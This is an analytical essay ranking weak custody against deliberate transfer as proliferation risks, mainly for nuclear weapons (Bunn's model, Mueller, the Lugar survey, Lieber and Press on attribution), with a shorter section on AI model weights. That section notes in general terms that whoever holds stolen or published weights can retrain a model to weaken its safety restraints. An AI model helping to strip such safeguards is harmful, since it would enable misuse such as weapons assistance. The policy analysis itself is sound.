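# Weak custody or deliberate transfer: how nuclear, biological and AI model-weight proliferation risks are ranked

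## What is being compared, and who has held which view

Proliferation is the spread of dangerous weapons, or of the means to make them, to new holders. It can happen through leakage, in which a holder loses the asset against its will through theft, diversion or carelessness, or through deliberate transfer, in which a holder chooses to provide the asset to a particular state or non-state group. Custody, the physical, personnel and accounting measures a holder uses to keep control, protects against leakage. It doesn't stop a holder who wants to transfer the asset, so defences against deliberate transfer have to influence the holder's choice through threats, bargains and sometimes force.

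Governments have limited money and attention to prevent proliferation, and American analysts have argued since the collapse of the Soviet Union about which risks to address first. Most of the argument concerns nuclear weapons and the fear that a terrorist group will get one. The same question now arises for the weights of advanced AI models, the files that hold what a model has learned.

### The dispute of 2001 to 2006

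Three months after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush (2001), in *President Speaks on War Effort to Citadel Cadets*, said that rogue states were "clearly the most likely sources" of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons for terrorists. *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, a chapter of the White House's 2002 National Security Strategy, gave his administration's reasons. It defined rogue states as a small number of regimes that brutalise their own people, violate treaties, sponsor terrorism and want weapons of mass destruction. It said that the states that sponsored terror overlapped with those that pursued such weapons. The administration claimed the right to strike first because it doubted that the threat of retaliation would restrain leaders willing to gamble with their people's lives, and it expected even less from deterrence against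 terrorists who sought martyrdom and had no country to lose.

Bush also saw value in custody. In the same speech he promised more money for work with Russia, including security at its nuclear sites. According to the Arms Control Association, his administration first questioned the programmes that secured Russian stocks and then, in June 2002, committed at least $10 billion to them over ten years. Some of his officials thought the custody problem was largely under control. Bunn and Wier (2005), in *The Seven Myths of Nuclear Terrorism*, quote Under Secretary of State John Bolton as saying that for some years there had been no "significant risk" of a Russian weapon reaching terrorists. So the two sides disagreed about which danger should come first, but few people on either side wanted to ignore the other danger.

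The government had already received the opposite ranking when Bush took office. In January 2001 a bipartisan task force of the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, led by former senator Howard Baker and former White House counsel Lloyd Cutler, said the "most urgent unmet national security threat" was the risk that someone would steal weapons or weapons-usable material in Russia and sell it to terrorists or hostile states. It proposed securing or neutralising all such material in Russia within eight to ten years, at a cost of up to $30 billion, which it put at less than one percent of the defence budget.

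Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former assistant secretary of defense, sat on that task force. In a talk on his book *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004), he named Russia as the most likely place for terrorists to get a bomb. His reason was that Russia had the most weapons and material, much of it in places where thieves might reach it, not that he suspected the Russians of wanting to lose any. He compared terrorists to the bank robber Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. Allison wanted nuclear material locked up as securely as the gold in Fort Knox. He also worried about deliberate transfer, though he is often described as concerned only with custody. He called North Korea the "most promiscuous proliferator on earth" and expected it to sell to whoever would pay. By 2007, in The Evening Bulletin's *No Loose Nukes*, he ranked North Korea "a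 close second" to Russia as a source. Two of the "Three No's" in his programme (no new production of bomb material, no new nuclear states) concern what governments choose to do.

Matthew Bunn, also at Harvard and a former White House science adviser, quotes Bush's sentence in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) and disagrees with it. He argues that in all but a few circumstances a state is extremely unlikely to give terrorists a weapon, because it would be handing its greatest military power to people it could not control, and might be traced and destroyed for it. Anyone who thinks hostile states are the main source will conclude that the solution is to confront them, and Bunn traces both the doctrine of pre-emption and much of the rationale for the Iraq war to that belief. His own priorities were counterterrorism and a global campaign to secure or empty the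 most vulnerable sites.

John Mueller, a scholar of international relations, thinks both camps fear something that will almost certainly not happen. In *The Atomic Terrorist*, Mueller (2008) divides a nuclear terrorist plot into independent barriers: a group must obtain highly enriched uranium (HEU), recruit specialists and keep the work secret for a long time. He calls the chance of getting past all of them "vanishingly small". According to a Cato Institute summary of his case, if Russian warheads were easy to steal, one would already be missing, and warheads soon stop working without maintenance. Thieves with a Pakistani bomb would still have to defeat its arming codes. Mueller agrees with Bunn that fear of detection and retaliation makes deliberate transfer unlikely. They disagree about theft and about how hard it is to build a bomb afterwards.

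Brian Jenkins, a terrorism analyst at the research organisation RAND, reaches a related conclusion by a different argument, which Henry Sokolski summarises in his introduction to *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat* (Jenkins and Lauder 2016). Jenkins considers the threat overblown and thinks officials should treat it as a lesser part of a bigger problem, that of states acquiring and using nuclear weapons. In his view, measures that keep states from getting the bomb and protect existing weapons and material from seizure would largely deal with the terrorist threat as well. In the same working paper, John Lauder, who once ran the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, argues that the threat is growing and that governments should hedge against it now.

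Sceptics of nuclear terrorism can point to many failed predictions. In *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Mueller recalls that the physicist Theodore Taylor warned in the early 1970s that it might already be too late to stop terrorists from making a few bombs. Allison (2009) answered the sceptics that risk equals likelihood times consequences, so even a small chance of an immense disaster deserves great effort. That is a fair reply to someone who wants to ignore nuclear terrorism, but it doesn't help much in ranking weak custody against deliberate transfer. A stolen bomb and a donated bomb of the same size would do the same damage, so counting the consequences raises the risk from each route by the same factor.

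### The four acquisition paths

An acquisition path is a route by which a group could obtain the asset. Bunn's model has four, and he separates them because each calls for different countermeasures:

- Outsider theft: people without authorised access, and without inside help, take the material from a site or a transport.
- Insider theft: someone with authorised access takes it or helps others to.
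- Black-market purchase: the group buys it from people who have already stolen it.
- Provision by a state: a government that owns it deliberately hands it over.

The number of cases in each category depends on how the categories are defined. Bunn counts a joint operation, such as a guard switching off an alarm for an armed gang, as insider theft, because the gang had to win over someone with access and gained that person's knowledge of the security system. He leaves out sales to middlemen in which the selling government has no say over the final buyer, because he thinks they are too unlikely to model.

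Three of the four paths begin with a failure of custody: the two kinds of theft and the black market, whose goods come mainly from earlier thefts. Better security at the source therefore makes all three less likely, although it does nothing about material stolen years ago. Only provision by a state corresponds to deliberate transfer. When a senior official sells on the side, the sale is deliberate transfer if the government consented and insider theft if it did not, but outsiders may have trouble finding out whether it consented.

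### Why the material is the bottleneck

The custody argument is unusually strong in the nuclear case because a nuclear explosive needs weapons-usable material, either HEU or separated plutonium, and a terrorist group cannot make either. Allison says that producing these materials takes a multibillion-dollar plant and about a decade of work, and that Iran had been trying for some eighteen years when he spoke. Bunn (2009), in *Reducing the greatest risks of nuclear theft & terrorism*, adds that more than 90 percent of the effort in the Manhattan Project went into producing the material.

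The remaining work is much easier. In the simplest design, a gun-type bomb, the builder slams two pieces of HEU together at high speed. The United States dropped a bomb of this kind on Hiroshima without testing the design first. Allison estimates that a group with about 100 pounds of HEU could have a working device within a year. Bunn quotes a congressional Office of Technology Assessment study which found that a small group with a modest machine shop and no access to secret literature could possibly design and build a crude device. Mueller disputes how easy this would be. In the Belfer Center's *All Stocks of Weapons-Usable Nuclear Materials Worldwide Must be Protected*, Bunn and Evgeniy Maslin concede that it would be among the most complex operations any terrorist group has ever carried out.

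Nuclear material is hard to find once it has been stolen. Enough for a bomb fits in a suitcase, and its radiation is too weak for border officials to detect easily. The owner knows exactly where to put the guards before a theft, but afterwards the material could be anywhere, and Bunn reckons that finding it becomes a thousand times harder.

Bunn concludes that states can prevent nuclear terrorism by keeping their weapons, plutonium and HEU under tight control. This argument assumes that terrorist groups cannot make the material, that states can guard it, and that states will not give it away. Physical security affects only the second assumption. Bunn states the third openly and bases it on the fear of retaliation. Anyone who rejects it, as the Bush administration did for rogue states, can accept all the physics and still deny that custody is enough. In the Los Angeles Times piece *Preventable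 Nightmare*, Allison limits the argument to nuclear weapons. He says that nuclear terrorism, unlike bioterrorism, is a finite problem with a finite response.

### Model weights and how they spread

A modern AI model is a very large network of simple calculations, and its weights are the numbers that govern them. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model performs well. For a leading model, this takes a great deal of computing power and skill, but the result is a set of files. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model and alter it.

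Possession of a model's weights matters because it lets the holder get around the developer's safeguards. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor requests and refuse some of them. It cannot do this for a copy on someone else's machines, and the new holder can retrain that copy to weaken any restraint the developer trained into it.

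Model weights can spread in three ways. The first is theft or leak, by hackers, by an employee or through carelessness, which matches leakage in the nuclear case. The second is deliberate transfer, in which a developer gives the weights to a recipient it chooses, such as a partner company or a government. The third is open-weight release, in which a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Open-weight release is already common, and nothing in the nuclear debate resembles it. The developer acts on purpose, as in a deliberate transfer, but does not choose the recipients, so terrorists and hostile states can download the weights too. Secure storage does not prevent such a release, and the threats that might stop a government from arming a particular group do not obviously apply to a company that publishes for everyone.

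Distillation belongs with these three. It means training one model on another's outputs, which copies some of the other model's abilities without access to its weights, so even perfect custody of the weight files would not prevent it.

Model weights also differ from nuclear material in that they can be copied. An inventory can in principle show that uranium is missing, but a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place and can make as many further copies as he likes.

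### Three questions inside "greater risk"

The ranking of weak custody and deliberate transfer can depend on whether people are asking which is more likely, which would do more harm, or where additional effort would reduce risk more.

Bush directly disagreed with Allison and Bunn about likelihood. He called rogue states the most likely source, while Allison named Russia. In Bunn's illustrative figures, approaching a state succeeds far less often than attempting theft.

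Harm is a separate matter. *Deadly Arsenals*, in a chapter carried by Brookings (2016), calls a conventional attack on infrastructure the most likely terrorist threat and a nuclear explosion the most devastating, and recommends giving most attention to the second. The harm from nuclear proliferation depends largely on what terrorists obtain. Allison notes that they could set off a working weapon the same day, but would need months to build a crude one from HEU. Either a state transfer or a theft could supply a finished weapon. For weights, harm depends on how capable the model is and how many people end up with it, and publication reaches more people than any single theft.

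Budget decisions depend on the third question. If a cheap fence would halve a one-in-fifty risk and no known measure would change a one-in-twenty risk, the fence should be funded first. Bunn treats policy disputes as, in effect, disputes about which factor governments can best reduce, and he concludes that they can do the most by stopping theft at the source. He could be right about that even if Bush was right about likelihood, because security upgrades reduce the risk from three paths at once and cost far less than a war. The best use of money also changes as security improves. By 2009 Bunn judged that Russia had fixed most of its worst gaps of the 1990s, so further spending there would achieve less. He also warns that determined attackers may respond to better guards by bringing more people and better weapons.

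### Terrorist group or state

All of this may be different when the recipient is a state. The bottleneck argument applies to groups that cannot produce their own material. A state can build the plants if it is willing to wait, so stolen material saves it time, and guarding the world's stocks cannot keep it from getting material. Know-how is also more useful to a state because it has the industry to apply it. Baker and Cutler's task force worried that hostile states might buy Russian material and hire unpaid Russian scientists. It cited the 1998 arrest of an employee of the Sarov weapons laboratory on charges of trying to sell weapon designs to agents of Iraq and Afghanistan for $3 million.

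The case against deliberate transfer is also weaker when the recipient is another government. Bunn's argument depends on a supplier's fear of what a group it cannot control would do with the bomb. A government has territory and a population to lose, and a supplier may trust it to keep the weapon as a deterrent. Allison, who ranked theft from Russia first among the ways terrorists might get a bomb, predicted that if Iran acquired nuclear weapons, Saudi Arabia would buy some from Pakistan.

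What a recipient can do with model weights depends on its computing power and engineering skill. A state that already has chips and AI researchers can run a stolen frontier model at scale and use it to improve its own models. A small group with the same files may only be able to run the model slowly or on rented machines, though that could be enough for some purposes, such as getting advice on making a pathogen.

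## Probability models and expert estimates

Bunn disagreed with Bush about where terrorists would most likely get a bomb, and he quantified the disagreement in his 2006 model. The model covers only terrorist groups, not states that want to arm themselves. Its numbers are illustrative, and Bunn invites readers who dislike them to use their own. Readers can therefore see which assumptions rank weak custody above deliberate transfer, and how much those assumptions would have to change to reverse the ranking.

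### How the model works

Bunn starts with the number of terrorist groups that want a nuclear weapon and have some chance of getting one (Nn). Each group has some probability of making a serious attempt in a given year (Pa). Multiplying the two gives the expected number of attempts per year (A).

An attempt follows one of the four acquisition paths. Each path needs two numbers: the probability that the group chooses it, and the probability that an attempt along it succeeds. A group that gets hold of something must then turn it into a device that works (Pw), and deliver and detonate that device (Pd). The probability that a single attempt ends in a nuclear explosion is therefore:

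Ps = (Po × Pos + Pi × Pis + Pb × Pbs + Pn × Pns) × Pw × Pd

The letters o, i, b and n stand for outsider theft, insider theft, the black market and provision by a nation-state. In each pair, the first term is the probability of choosing the path and the second is the probability of success on it. The probability of at least one attack in a year is one minus the probability that every attempt fails:

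Pc = 1 − (1 − Ps)^A

In the general version of the model, every probability can vary by group and by attempt. In his example, Bunn uses the same probabilities for all groups.

Some earlier modellers gave each facility a fixed chance of theft, or let the risk rise with the tonnage of material. Bunn thinks it more realistic to assume that a few groups will make a few attempts, and that they will choose the sites with the weakest security. On that assumption, a site with enough material for a thousand bombs is hardly more dangerous than one with enough for ten, and improving security at a few badly guarded sites could remove much of the risk.

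### The illustrative numbers

Bunn assumes two capable groups, each with a 30 percent chance of making an attempt in any year, or 0.6 attempts a year in total. He assumes that a group that has acquired something has a 40 percent chance of making it work and, if it does, a 70 percent chance of setting it off at the target. He assumes the following for the four paths.

| Path | Chance of choosing it | Chance of success | Product | Share of total |
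|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider theft | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 20% |
| Insider theft | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 45% |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 30% |
| State provision | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5% |

The products add up to 0.20, so one attempt in five obtains a weapon or material. Multiplying by 0.4 and 0.7 gives a 5.6 percent chance that any one attempt ends in an explosion. At 0.6 attempts a year, the chance of an explosion is 3.4 percent a year and 29 percent over ten years. Bunn puts the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, so the expected loss is $1.17 trillion a decade. The three paths that depend on failures of custody account for 95 percent of that loss.

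The sum printed in Bunn's article contains a misprint. It shows 0.2 × 0.5 for the state path, but the second factor should be 0.05. Bunn gives that value in his list and again, as 5 percent, in his text, and only 0.05 produces his result of 0.056. With 0.5, the chance per attempt would be 8.1 percent, the ten-year risk would be about 40 percent, and state provision would be the largest of the four paths, so Bunn's model would produce Bush's ranking.

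### What each policy would achieve

Bunn uses the model to estimate the effect of better security. He assumes that upgrades would halve the success rates of outsider and insider theft but cut black-market success by only 40 percent, since thieves already hold some material. He also assumes that worse prospects would discourage some groups, reducing attempts by a fifth. Under these assumptions, the ten-year risk falls from 29 to 14 percent.

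He does not run the same exercise for the state path, but using his inputs, the ten-year risk would be about 28 percent if every approach to a government failed.

| Change | Ten-year risk | Who worked it out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | Bunn |
| Custody upgrades, and a fifth fewer attempts | 14% | Bunn |
| The same upgrades, but no fall in attempts | 17% | Arithmetic from his inputs |
| Every approach to a state fails | 28% | Arithmetic from his inputs |
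| Groups give up on states and try the other three paths instead | 34% | Arithmetic from his inputs |

The seemingly perverse result in the last row arises because, in Bunn's example, a group that approaches a government usually fails. A policy that persuades the group to bribe a guard instead therefore makes an attack more likely. This is hardly a reason to leave the state path open, but it means the benefit of closing any path depends on what the groups blocked from it do next.

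Bunn also tests a counterterrorism policy that eliminates a fifth of the groups and cuts the success rate of the rest by 40 percent. He reports a fall to 9.4 percent, which would make the policy more effective than the custody upgrades. But his published calculation applies the 40 percent cut to 0.034 instead of the per-attempt figure of 0.056. With the correct figure, the result is about 15 percent, so the two policies are almost equally effective.

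These figures exclude the cost of the policy and the chance that it fails. Even so, the gap between 14 and 28 percent is large, and on Bunn's numbers no policy aimed only at the state path could do better than 28 percent.

### How wrong the 5 percent would have to be

The ranking depends only on the figures specific to each path. The number of groups, the frequency of attempts and the chance of detonation multiply the estimates for all four paths equally, so changing them changes the total but not the order.

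State provision would equal insider theft only if approaches to states succeeded 45 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09), nine times Bunn's figure. It would equal all three custody paths together only if they succeeded 95 percent of the time. Bunn's upgrades take 0.089 off the total of 0.20, while closing the state path takes off 0.01. Leaving aside any fall in attempts, these two policies would be equally useful only if approaches to states also succeeded about 45 percent of the time.

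The 45 percent threshold somewhat overstates the risk from weak custody relative to deliberate transfer. Bunn says that terrorists will choose whatever method they think most likely to work, so more groups would approach a government that was willing to help. If 30 percent of attempts relied on deliberate transfer, the same share as insider theft, a success rate of 30 percent would be enough to make the two risks equal.

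The other reason is that Bunn uses the same figure, 40 percent, for the chance of turning any acquisition into a working bomb, whatever its source. A government could hand over a finished weapon with instructions. If that weapon were certain to work, state provision would need a success rate of only 18 percent to match insider theft at Bunn's original shares, or 12 percent if groups also approached states as often as they tried insider theft. These assumptions are deliberately generous to state provision, and 12 percent is still more than double Bunn's 5 percent. But an analyst could accept 12 percent without taking an extreme view of rogue states, so the order of the paths is less certain than it appears from the 45 percent figure.

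The case for spending on custody is stronger than the case for the ranking of sources, because upgrades reduce risk on three paths at once. After Bunn's upgrades, state provision rises from about 5 percent to about 9 percent of the remaining risk, although no government has become more willing to make a transfer.

### Where the inputs come from

Bunn bases his 5 percent success rate for the state path on his deterrence argument. He knows of no historical evidence that a terrorist group has tried to obtain a nuclear weapon or nuclear material from a state, so there are no recorded attempts from which to calculate a rate. For the same reason, he thinks the 20 percent share he gives this path may be too high, though he adds that an attempt could have happened without becoming public.

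There is only a little historical evidence on the other paths. Bunn counts between three and six known acquisition attempts of any kind over fifteen years. If two groups made them, each had a 10 to 20 percent chance of making an attempt in a given year. Bunn's figure of 30 percent depends on his assumption that many attempts went undetected. If the known attempts were the only ones, his ten-year risk would be between about 11 and 21 percent, and the ranking of paths would stay the same.

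He found no confirmed case in which terrorists attacked a nuclear site from outside with the clear purpose of stealing weapons or material. This puzzles him, because some research reactors that run on HEU have had little more than a night watchman and a chain-link fence for security. Terrorists may not know which sites hold the material, or they may expect an open assault to set off a manhunt that would catch them before they could build a bomb. Insiders have stolen material, but no terrorist group appears to have initiated any of the confirmed thefts.

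Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried the black market, but neither managed to buy what it wanted. No known case involving stolen HEU or plutonium seems to have come close to a sale to a real buyer. Bunn allows that this could be selection bias, since police are less likely to catch competent thieves who already have a customer. A 20 percent success rate on the black market is therefore also a guess.

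The paths differ in how the suppliers have behaved. Seizures confirm that employees and others have taken weapons-usable material out of custody, while nobody has documented a government offering any to terrorists. This is evidence for Bunn's order, but it does not establish that the custody paths together outweigh state provision by nineteen to one.

### Mueller's chain of steps

Mueller also multiplies probabilities, but he divides the plot far more finely, into twenty barriers that include transport, machining, assembly and detonation. A group with an even chance of clearing each barrier would clear all twenty about once in a million tries. With a one-in-three chance at each, it would clear them all about once in 3.5 billion tries.

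Results like these are very sensitive to the probability assigned to each step. A group with an 87 percent chance of overcoming each of twenty obstacles would succeed about 6 percent of the time, which is roughly Bunn's figure for one attempt. Mueller and Bunn can therefore agree about what terrorists must do and still produce estimates that differ by a factor of tens of thousands, because Mueller gives the typical step a 50 percent chance of success, while Bunn in effect assumes that a competent group usually manages it.

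Multiplying the odds in this way also treats the barriers as independent, and they probably are not. A group with the discipline and money to steal HEU and move it across borders is more likely than most to be able to hire a good machinist. Getting through the earlier steps should therefore raise the probability of getting through each later one, so the true odds of overall success should be higher than Mueller's multiplication implies.

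Most of the obstacles Mueller lists come after the group has the material, so a government that supplied a finished weapon would remove many of them. With even odds at each step, skipping ten would multiply the chance of success by about a thousand. The harder it is to build a bomb, the more the danger shifts towards sources of complete weapons, whether a willing government or a thief in an arsenal. Mueller can accept this without worrying much about either route, because he thinks governments are very unlikely to be willing. Someone who shares his view of bomb-building but takes the Bush administration's view of rogue states would have good reason to rank deliberate transfer first.

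### What the experts in Lugar's survey thought

For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005), Richard Lugar, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, asked specialists directly about sources. He sent questionnaires to 132 people and received 85 replies from former cabinet members, intelligence chiefs, diplomats and scholars, including Allison.

One question asked how terrorists would most likely acquire a nuclear weapon or weapons-grade material: theft, black-market purchase, transfer or sale from a nuclear weapons state, or some other way. Of the 83 who answered, 63 chose the black market, alone or with another answer. Eight chose state transfer alone, and another 8 chose it with another answer. Lugar reports state transfer as the least likely of the methods listed.

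That matches Bunn's ranking in last place but not in first, since in his estimates the two kinds of theft together (0.13) outweigh the black market (0.06). Bunn's black market deals in stolen goods, so its risk comes from weak custody, but Lugar's questionnaire did not specify where the goods would come from. In their other answers, several respondents used "black market" for the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology to other countries, which is not an ordinary case of theft from a badly guarded site. Some of the 63 may have had sellers like him in mind.

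The choice of respondents may also have affected the results. Lugar did not survey officials then serving in the Bush administration, which excluded most of the people responsible for the opposite ranking. He left them out partly because some of the questions were provocative, although a few people replied before taking government jobs. Lugar had helped to create the American programme that secured Soviet weapons, and 27 of the 85 respondents named that programme or one of its aims as the top priority, while 14 named ending the Iranian and North Korean programmes. He says he tried to recruit from both left and right and that the survey was not a scientific poll.

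The best-known result was the average estimate of the risk of a nuclear attack within ten years, 29.2 percent. Bunn notes that his own 29 percent matches it by chance, and the two numbers measure different things, since Lugar asked about an attack by anyone, including governments. A few very high answers pulled up Lugar's average, and the median was only 20 percent. The four people who put the risk at 100 percent were wrong, since the decade passed without an attack. The other estimates are harder to judge, because even if the risk was 29 percent, there was about a seven in ten chance that no attack would happen.

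*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) collects reactions to the survey. Carl Bialik of the Wall Street Journal, for example, argued that arms experts naturally tend to overstate risk because greater danger makes their expertise more valuable. If he is right, the totals are too high. The same incentive might lead people who have spent their careers securing material to overrate theft. Outsiders could not look for such patterns because Lugar's office, citing privacy, refused researchers' request for the anonymous individual answers.

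More recent work doesn't settle the matter either. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, nuclear experts estimated a 5 percent chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than ten million people by 2045. A single crude terrorist bomb would be unlikely to kill that many.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, object to estimating the total at all. Insurers can price cover for young drivers because there are many accidents to count. For a rarer event, an analyst can start from similar events whose frequency is known and adjust by judgement. They argue that nuclear terrorism is too unlike any event with a known frequency for this to work, however good the analyst. They call it a "virtual risk", a term they take from John Adams, and their standard example is an invasion by hostile aliens.

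They point out that published estimates range from Mueller's one in three billion a year to Allison's better than one in two, a difference of nine orders of magnitude. The comparison is a little unfair because the two figures seem to measure different things. Bunn lists Allison's figure among estimates for a decade, and even odds over ten years come to about 7 percent a year. Mueller's figure matches the odds of overcoming twenty obstacles with a one-in-three chance at each, which would make it the probability that a single plot succeeds. Converting Allison's estimate to an annual one still leaves a gap of about eight orders of magnitude, which is too wide to be of much use to policymakers.

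Downes and Hobbs also criticise the event tree, a method that splits a plot into steps and multiplies their probabilities. Engineers developed it for systems such as nuclear reactors, whose parts do not adapt to new defences as terrorists do. After airports introduced metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists took more hostages and attempted more assassinations, with a similar loss of life. Bunn acknowledges that attackers adapt, yet his formula has no term for it. The analyst must also supply the probability that a group will choose the black market, which is something a good model should predict. Downes and Hobbs make the same complaint about Lugar's survey. The popularity of the black-market answer depends on unstated assumptions about which group is buying and what it wants, so in their view the figure is no evidence of how terrorists behave.

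Adaptation matters less to Bunn's ranking than it might seem. After the custody upgrades in his model, insider theft still succeeds 15 percent of the time, buying on the black market 12 percent and outsider theft 10 percent. If his 5 percent estimate for getting material from a government is right, a well-informed group would have no reason to switch to that path unless custody became much better still.

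Bunn had already acknowledged that nobody can calculate the risk reliably, and that the choice of model usually introduces more uncertainty than the choice of values. He argues that a model is still useful because it forces analysts to state their assumptions, breaks one impossible question into several for which there is often some evidence, and lets them compare policies even when the total risk is unknown. He adds that a risk well below 29 percent would still justify action, since even a 1 percent risk over ten years would mean an expected loss of $40 billion. Scouras raises a similar point about nuclear war in general in *Framing the Questions*, asking whether studying the risk could help policymakers even if it never yields a precise figure.

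Downes and Hobbs accept much of this defence. They call Bunn's model highly influential as a way of organising the debate, and they want groups of experts to work through such models together to find out where they disagree. But they reject presenting the output as a measurement.

Bunn's defence works better for some of his conclusions than for others. His policy comparisons don't depend on the size of the total, so not knowing how many groups exist or how well they build bombs does them little harm. They do depend on the 5 percent figure for the state path. Lugar's respondents shared the judgement behind that figure but had no more cases to draw on than Bunn did, so it can be no more reliable than the argument that a government would not dare make such a transfer.

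## Would a state hand a weapon to terrorists? Deterrence and attribution

Bunn's 5 percent figure for the state path rests on the claim that a government would not dare give terrorists a weapon. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, describes an earlier version of this claim. In the 1960s, some people feared that communists backed by Beijing would smuggle a nuclear device into the United States, but analysts concluded that China was unlikely to try because the United States would respond with a devastating nuclear attack.

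Most later work on the question was also deductive. The political scientists Keir Lieber of Georgetown University and Daryl Press of Dartmouth College tried to answer it with data. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), they asked how likely a sponsor would be to go undetected. They concluded that giving terrorists a bomb is about as dangerous for a government as using one itself.

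### Why a sponsor needs to stay anonymous

Lieber and Press argue that giving terrorists a bomb makes sense only for a leader who fears retaliation and expects nobody to find out that he supplied it. A leader who doesn't fear retaliation doesn't need terrorists, because he can attack with missiles, or with special forces where his missiles can't reach.

A leader's chances of escaping retaliation for giving terrorists a weapon depend on attribution. Investigators would have to identify the group that carried out the attack, and then the government that supplied it. Lieber and Press argue that both steps would probably succeed. If so, a transfer exposes the sponsor to the same retaliation as a direct attack, and a threat that deters a direct attack should also deter a transfer.

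A state that gives a weapon to terrorists takes on risks it would avoid by attacking directly. The group might reveal where it got the weapon or attack a target other than the one the state intended, according to *Who's afraid of nuclear terrorism?* (2013), The Wilson Quarterly's summary of an article. Leah adds that a government can instead help a terrorist group by giving it conventional arms, which keep the group's power limited.

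### What the attack data show

Since there has never been a nuclear terrorist attack, Lieber and Press studied conventional ones. They used data on more than 18,000 attacks from 1998 to 2008 from the START research consortium's Global Terrorism Database. They counted an attack as attributed if the database's researchers had identified the perpetrator. Some entries can be coded in more than one way, but Leah reports that the overall attribution rate stays between 40 and 45 percent however Lieber and Press code them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) gives the rate for the least deadly attacks.

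| Attacks counted | Share attributed |
|---|---|
| All attacks | 40–45% |
| 0 to 4 deaths, anywhere | 40% |
| More than 100 deaths, anywhere | 73% |
| 10 or more deaths, on the territory of the US or a major ally | 97% (36 of 37) |

The 97 percent figure is higher than the 73 percent figure because of whose territory the terrorists attacked, not because the attacks were deadlier. Its threshold is ten deaths, against a hundred for the 73 percent figure. This fits the paper's explanation that powerful countries put enormous effort into finding out who hurt them. It also means that deterrence protects some countries better than others. Worldwide, investigators never identified the perpetrators of more than a quarter of the deadliest attacks, so a government whose enemy is neither the United States nor one of its close allies has somewhat better odds of staying hidden.

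Thirty-seven attacks is a small number, and if they were a random sample, the true attribution rate could be as low as about 86 percent. Even at that rate, giving terrorists a weapon would be a terrible risk for a leader who wants to survive.

It is less clear how good the attributions are. A reader of *The Sham of All Fears*, Lieber and Press's summary of their own work, asked how many depend on the group admitting what it did. This matters because a group protecting a nuclear supplier might stay silent. Press's best example is a single but important case, September 11, when the US government firmly attributed the attacks to al-Qaeda well before the group claimed credit.

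### Do conventional attacks predict nuclear ones?

A nuclear explosion would destroy much of the evidence investigators normally use. Lieber and Press answer that the victim would use all its money, threats and force to find the source, and that other countries would rush to help. Even hostile governments would want to clear their names, as Iran and Pakistan did when they gave intelligence to the United States after September 11. Very few governments could have supplied a nuclear weapon, so investigators would also have fewer suspects than after an attack with ordinary explosives, which terrorists can buy from many sellers.

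These are good reasons to expect a larger investigation, but a government planning a nuclear attack would also take more care to keep its role secret than the groups in the database did. Most of those groups had no government sponsor whose survival depended on their secrecy. The database can't show whether the larger investigation or the greater secrecy would have more effect.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepts Lieber and Press's conclusion and finds it almost too obvious to need statistics, but objects that some commentators used their article to dismiss nuclear terrorism altogether. Lieber and Press examined only deliberate transfer, and the Center considers theft a much more realistic danger. The world then held roughly 1.39 million kilograms of HEU, and Lieber and Press note that the amount needed for a crude bomb is smaller than the rounding error in that figure.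 Their article therefore gives most support to people who already consider weak custody the greater risk.

### From the group to the government behind it

Lieber and Press think the second step of attribution would be easy because investigators would start with few suspects. Of the six states they list as sponsors of terrorist groups, only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one, and only Iran seemed likely to get either soon. Few established terrorist groups have a state sponsor, and those that do usually have just one.

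A sponsor can't easily avoid this problem by choosing an unfamiliar group. It would want partners that have carried out complex operations and kept the sponsor's secrets for years, and investigators already associate those groups with the sponsor. *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a Belfer Center policy brief, calls it implausible that Pakistan would trust its future to Hezbollah, which Iran sponsors, or that Iran would rely on the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba.

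Some of the coding required judgement. Press says listing Iran as a sponsor of al-Qaeda was a close call. He and Lieber included Iran because a second possible sponsor makes attribution harder, so the choice worked against their argument.

North Korea is a more serious problem for the list. It had nuclear weapons in 2013, but Lieber and Press did not count it as a sponsor of terrorism. A government that sells a bomb for cash doesn't need an existing relationship with the buyer, so knowing the group's usual patrons would not lead investigators to the seller. In *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* (2016), Litwak, a former White House nonproliferation official, calls North Korea the one state that might sell a weapon or nuclear technology to terrorists. Levi's *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism* (2008) also treats it as the exception among nuclear states. Levi thinks selling nuclear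 material would be a big step up from selling missiles, but he can't rule out that the regime would take it for the right price.

Leah also points out that the argument assumes the supplier is a state, when it could be an individual such as A. Q. Khan.

A sponsor state might also admit that the bomb was its own but claim that someone stole it. Lieber and Press consider this excuse nearly as suicidal as a direct attack, because nobody would give a suspected regime the benefit of the doubt. A reader of their summary asked Press whether a government could instead blame a few expendable officers. The reader noted that Pakistan and Iran have security services that act with some independence, and that the United States punished Pakistan only lightly after finding Osama bin Laden there. Press predicted that the Iranian regime would hang an adviser who proposed destroying two Israeli cities through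 Hezbollah, then blaming a rogue commander and trusting in the enemy's sense of fairness.

Press is probably right about how Israel or the United States would react to such a story. But his reply assumes that the victim would punish a government whose guilt it could not prove. Levi thinks that even if scientists traced the material with complete confidence, it is extraordinarily unlikely that Washington could be certain whether the country's leaders had approved the transfer.

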